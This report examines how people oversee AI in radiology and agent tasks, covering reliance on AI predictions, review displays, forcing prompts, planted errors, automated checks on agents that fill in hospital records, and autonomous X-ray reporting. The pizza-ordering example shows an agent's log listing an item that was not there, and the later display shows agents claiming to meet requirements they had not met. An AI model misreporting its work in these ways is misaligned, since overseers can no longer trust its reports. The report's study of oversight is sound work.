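There is little evidence that radiologists do better if they answer before seeing the AI's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 227 radiologists. In one version, 35 of them read 50 chest X-rays unaided and then again with an AI's predictions. The researchers used this order to observe how radiologists revise an answer, not to test whether answering first helps. Across all versions of the experiment, the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy on average.

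Liu and colleagues' review found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI output together. Answering before seeing the AI output may protect people from wrong suggestions, but it may also make them defend their own mistakes. Radiologists in PRAIM, who saw an alert only after calling an examination normal, rejected more than half of the alerts.

The main drawback is the time needed for a second look at every case. Readings in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took 2.8 minutes on average, so a second look of only 30 seconds would add about 18%. If people know that the software's marks will follow, their first look could also become less thorough, as in research by Du-Crow and colleagues.

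### What the hospital keeps on record

Radiologists may follow an AI partly because a recorded disagreement could count against them later. In 2023, Bernstein and colleagues published a small test of this idea in which six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays several times. The researchers invented the AI results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong.

When the supposed AI missed an abnormality, the radiologists missed it about 33% of the time if they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result, and 27% if they believed it would delete the result. Without AI, they missed only about 3%. Outlining suspicious areas reduced the misses to 21%, even when radiologists believed the hospital would keep the result. The belief that results would be deleted made a smaller difference to false alarms, reducing how often radiologists accepted them from 86% to 81%.

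Deletion takes almost no reading time, but the hospital loses the record it needs to measure the software's errors and to find out later whether a radiologist rejected a correct alert. Telling readers that a finding came from AI, which helped in the Strasbourg study, avoids this problem.

### Showing an AI agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. An AI agent can take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a person can look through a list of them to find where it went wrong. In an early test, participants found the list too long and missed small errors. One participant ordered a pizza and believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the basket when there were only two.

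The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to judge whether the agent's answers to research questions were correct. Half were wrong. The counts in this table are inferred from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

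| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time taken when they identified an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of only two answers. Participants rejected two fewer correct answers but found no more errors than before.

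The increase in confidence could do harm at work, since a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague. The display may have caused the increase by putting a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate increase or decrease in accuracy.

### Prompts that make people think first

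Designers can also require reviewers to answer a question about the AI's output before they accept it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. It should help reviewers catch more errors by interrupting the habit of approving anything that looks plausible.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared several such prompts in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it into the drafts. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to predict what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

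People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if question. But they didn't do significantly better than people with no prompt, and a company needs that comparison to decide whether to add a prompt. After adjustment for the task and participants' characteristics, the assumptions group's odds of judging the work accurately were less than half those of the group without a prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Before adjustment, the assumptions group had the highest accuracy. These conflicting results don't support the paper's claim that the assumptions prompt was an effective remedy.

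Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although this combination did not significantly improve accuracy. Some people in follow-up interviews did return to source material they had skipped, so a prompt can change how people check without making them more successful.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. People often found the most effective ones the most frustrating. A service worker who has to answer the same question before sending each of 100 drafts may soon answer it without thinking.

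### Planted errors

Supervisors could measure catch rates in routine work by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments. Airport security has a similar system, threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener learns afterwards that the picture was inserted.

Planting errors might also raise the catch rate, because reviewers would see errors more often and get immediate feedback on the ones they missed. Evans and colleagues showed that planting can be done in a hospital when they added old mammograms to routine screening, but they did it to measure detection rather than improve it.

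Measuring a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal", so reading 100 extra ones would take less than half an hour. Preparing them would take longer, and the hospital would have to make sure that no planted case led to a real report or phone call. With AI-drafted replies to customers, the software would have to block a planted draft even if the worker approved it.

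The measured catch rate is likely to be too high when real errors are rare, because of the low-prevalence effect. If a radiologist reads 5,000 "normal" examinations a year, adding 100 with cancer makes cancer about 150 times as common as radiologists found it to be in that group in PRAIM. A hospital should also plant some correct outputs to measure the spoil rate, and the errors it plants should be as subtle as the model's real ones.

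### A second automated check

Software can also check the model's output before a person sees it. This lowers the number of errors that reach the reviewer instead of raising the share the reviewer catches. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with six AI agents that filled in simulated hospital records.

Each agent had to record who knew about a finding, prepare notes for a cancer meeting or update a patient's follow-up. In about half of the tasks, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The researchers ran every task with ordinary access controls, then added fixed rules, and finally added a language model that compared each proposed entry with its sources.

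| Safeguards | Tasks with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Access controls only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a language model added | 13.2% |

Together, the two checks prevented about a third of the high-severity errors, lowering their rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone could have been due to chance. The researchers also tried a more powerful checking model with two of the agents, but it brought no further improvement.

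Together, the two checks blocked 595 entries across 546 tasks, but only 191 of those entries (32%) contained an error. The agents could revise blocked entries themselves, so the false alarms did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks they completed. The average time an agent spent on a task rose from about 156 to 185 seconds, excluding the checker's time. If a person had to deal with every block, the false alarms would be a much greater burden.

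The checks were weakest against errors that the records appeared to support. Even with both checks in place, 17.4% of the tasks with misleading information ended in a high-severity error. Agents had usually opened the misleading document and often cited it. A human reviewer might also find the document convincing, but no human reviewed the entries in this simulation.

### The argument for dividing cases

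None of these changes reliably makes a person and a model work better together. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their experiment that hospitals should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

The experiment used 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. Radiologists saw each chest X-ray by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and estimates the probability of each finding from the image alone. The main analysis covered two findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference answers of five experienced chest radiologists.

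The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make those estimates more accurate on average. It also slowed the radiologists down by 4%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

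The researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source, using odds (the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent):

Log odds with AI = 0.26 × evidence from AI + 0.88 × log odds without AI

Someone who combined the two correctly would give both a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of a cloudy area, and the AI's output is nine times as likely if the area is there as if it isn't. If the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist, the correct probability is 90%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would say 64%. Agarwal and colleagues call giving the AI's evidence too little weight automation neglect, and it is a form of under-reliance.

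Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, but with that error alone, its advice would still have helped a bit. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose 20% of patients have a cloudy area, and a radiologist and an AI both look at a faint shadow. The AI gives a probability of 40%. A radiologist who compares this with the usual 20% will take it as new evidence of disease. But the radiologist has already considered the shadow, so an estimate of only 40% may be a reason to become less suspicious.

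These mistakes cancelled out the benefits. In about a quarter of readings, the researchers' model predicted that the AI would help, and the average error fell by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the other three-quarters, where radiologists might overreact or move in the wrong direction, the average error rose by three to four points. The AI's predictions helped most when they showed high confidence that nothing was wrong, and did harm when they were uncertain.

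Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the cheapest way to assign cases of suspected cloudy areas, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed finding cost less than $100, the AI would decide nearly all the cases alone. As that cost rose, radiologists would read up to 51% of them, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would lead to fewer costly mistakes than having unaided radiologists read every case, and would save $4.90 of reading time per patient.

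No hospital has tested this division as the experiment defined it. The calculation also covers only one finding at a time, and an X-ray on which the AI confidently rules out a cloudy area may still show a broken rib. Radiologists who receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI may start to read them differently. Better training could weaken the argument for separating the AI's work from the radiologists', since radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would do best with the AI's help on many more cases.

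### Software that reports normal X-rays alone

A simpler division of work is already on the market in Europe. Oxipit's ChestLink reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and leaves all the others to people. It has a CE mark as a class IIb device, and its certificate describes it as "standalone", according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. The company says the mark allows it to sell ChestLink in 32 European markets.

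Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy, confirms in *Autonomous Radiology AI* that ChestLink's declaration of conformity is valid, but it prefers the term "partial autonomy". The medical imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, ChestLink's maker, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. ChestLink's CE mark doesn't show how many hospitals let the software work alone.

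British hospitals have been more cautious. NICE advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology, and one of its committees noted that regulation generally requires clinicians to report X-rays alongside the software. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) introduced chest X-ray software in August, but only to support the clinicians who write the reports. In the US, none of the FDA's four categories of radiology software described earlier is meant for a product that reports scans by itself.

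The best figures on misses come from a silent trial, in which software analyses real patients' scans without affecting their care. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise CXR, a different product from ChestLink, on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The software classed 12,422 (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or partly hidden behind other structures.

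Storey and colleagues report that the software missed 0.05% of all the X-rays. For a hospital that wants the software to report normal X-rays on its own, the relevant figure is the miss rate among X-rays it classed as normal, which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

Companies' claims are hard to compare with this figure. Oxipit (2026) claims 99.9% sensitivity for ChestLink, meaning the share of abnormal X-rays that the software catches. Clinical Services Journal's *Early findings of AI study at Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust* reports that another product, qXR, was 99.7% accurate in identifying normal X-rays. That may be the share of X-rays the software called normal that really were normal. If so, qXR would be wrong about three of every 1,000 X-rays it called normal, which is about the same rate as in the silent trial.

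### Is the software better on these X-rays?

The software can safely replace the radiologist only if it does at least as well as the radiologist would on the X-rays it reports alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a very low probability of disease, it did better alone than radiologists did using it. In PRAIM's simulation, detection barely fell when no human read the "normal" mammograms.

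The silent trial is less conclusive. Based on its percentages, radiologists disagreed in their reports with about 750 of the software's 12,422 normal results. A program that sorted the reports had mislabelled 412 of the cases under review. If all of those were among the 750, about 340 real disagreements remained, including the 31 important misses. The other 300 or so could have been minor findings or false alarms by radiologists. The trial also couldn't count abnormalities that both the software and the radiologist missed.

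At $10 a reading, having radiologists check all 12,422 X-rays would cost about $4,000 for each important miss they corrected. At the same price, even a single reading of PRAIM's "normal" mammograms would cost about $77,000 for each cancer found. A missed lung cancer could easily do more than $4,000 of harm, so on these figures, the case for keeping a human reader is stronger for chest X-rays than for those mammograms. The figures don't include the cost of false alarms, or of delays for other patients if there are too few radiologists.

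### Can the hospital identify them beforehand?

The hospital has to choose these X-rays without knowing the correct diagnoses, so it relies on how certain the software is. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink could report 15% to 40% of a department's daily X-rays. A stricter certainty threshold would clear fewer X-rays but should also result in fewer missed abnormalities.

Even a strict threshold leaves some confident errors. The hospital could exclude patients at higher risk, such as those with a history of cancer, but then the software would save less work.

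Studies may also make the task look easier than it is. NICE's committee was concerned that some had left out poor-quality images or X-rays with very small lung nodules. Only one study covered patients referred for an X-ray by their family doctors. A hospital can't assume that software works equally well on blurred images or patient groups that the studies excluded.

### Will it work after a change?

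Software that passes a test at one hospital may perform differently when the scanner or patients change, as Google's mammography software did in London. If software were reading scans without a radiologist and its scores drifted downwards, it would clear more patients with disease.

Oxipit starts by analysing a hospital's past X-rays and reports, which may cover a couple of years. Radiologists and the company's medical staff then check the software's reports, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. The software was in supervised use for more than a year before certification and processed over 500,000 images. These steps can reveal a mismatch between the software and the hospital at the start, but a scanner bought later would need a new test.

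### Would anyone notice?

Once radiologists stop reading the cleared X-rays, the hospital no longer has their reports to compare with the software's. It could ask radiologists to read a random sample, but misses are too rare for a small sample to reveal much. Checking 5% of the silent trial's normal results would mean reading about 620 X-rays a year and finding one or two important misses. If the miss rate doubled, the sample would contain about three. The hospital would have to check roughly 3,500 X-rays for a good chance of detecting the change, which would take more than five years at that rate.

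ChestLink gives hospitals daily summaries of the cases it has reported. A sudden rise in the share of X-rays it clears would be a warning, but that share, like the recall rate in London, can't show whether the software is clearing the right patients. Hospitals could test this with planted cases, this time to measure the software's errors instead of a reviewer's. They could give it old X-rays with known disease, especially after an update, and add recent ones from each new scanner.

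### Objections from radiologists' organisations

The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America objected to autonomous software in a 2020 letter to the FDA. They doubted that the agency could provide reasonable assurance of its safety without more rigorous testing and continued monitoring over a product's life. Supporters of software like ChestLink can reply that it does a much narrower job than a radiologist, and that each hospital can test it on its own X-rays before letting it work alone. These points partly answer the demand for testing, but the demand for monitoring is harder to meet because misses are rare.

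Radiologists can also use information that the software lacks, such as a patient's symptoms or earlier scans. Agarwal and colleagues found that the clinical history made radiologists more accurate, which supports this objection. The reply is that such information matters less when the image is clearly normal. A silent trial can help test whether that is true of the images the software selects, if experts review the misses together with the patients' histories.

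Keeping a radiologist in the process doesn't guarantee safety either. Radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore took a median of 12 seconds to report each X-ray that software had classed as "normal". At that speed, a radiologist would get through 400 normal results in about 80 minutes, and at the rate found in the silent trial, one of them would be an important miss. The trial's radiologists found those misses without acting on the software's results, but a radiologist who sees the word "normal" first and has only 12 seconds may overlook them.
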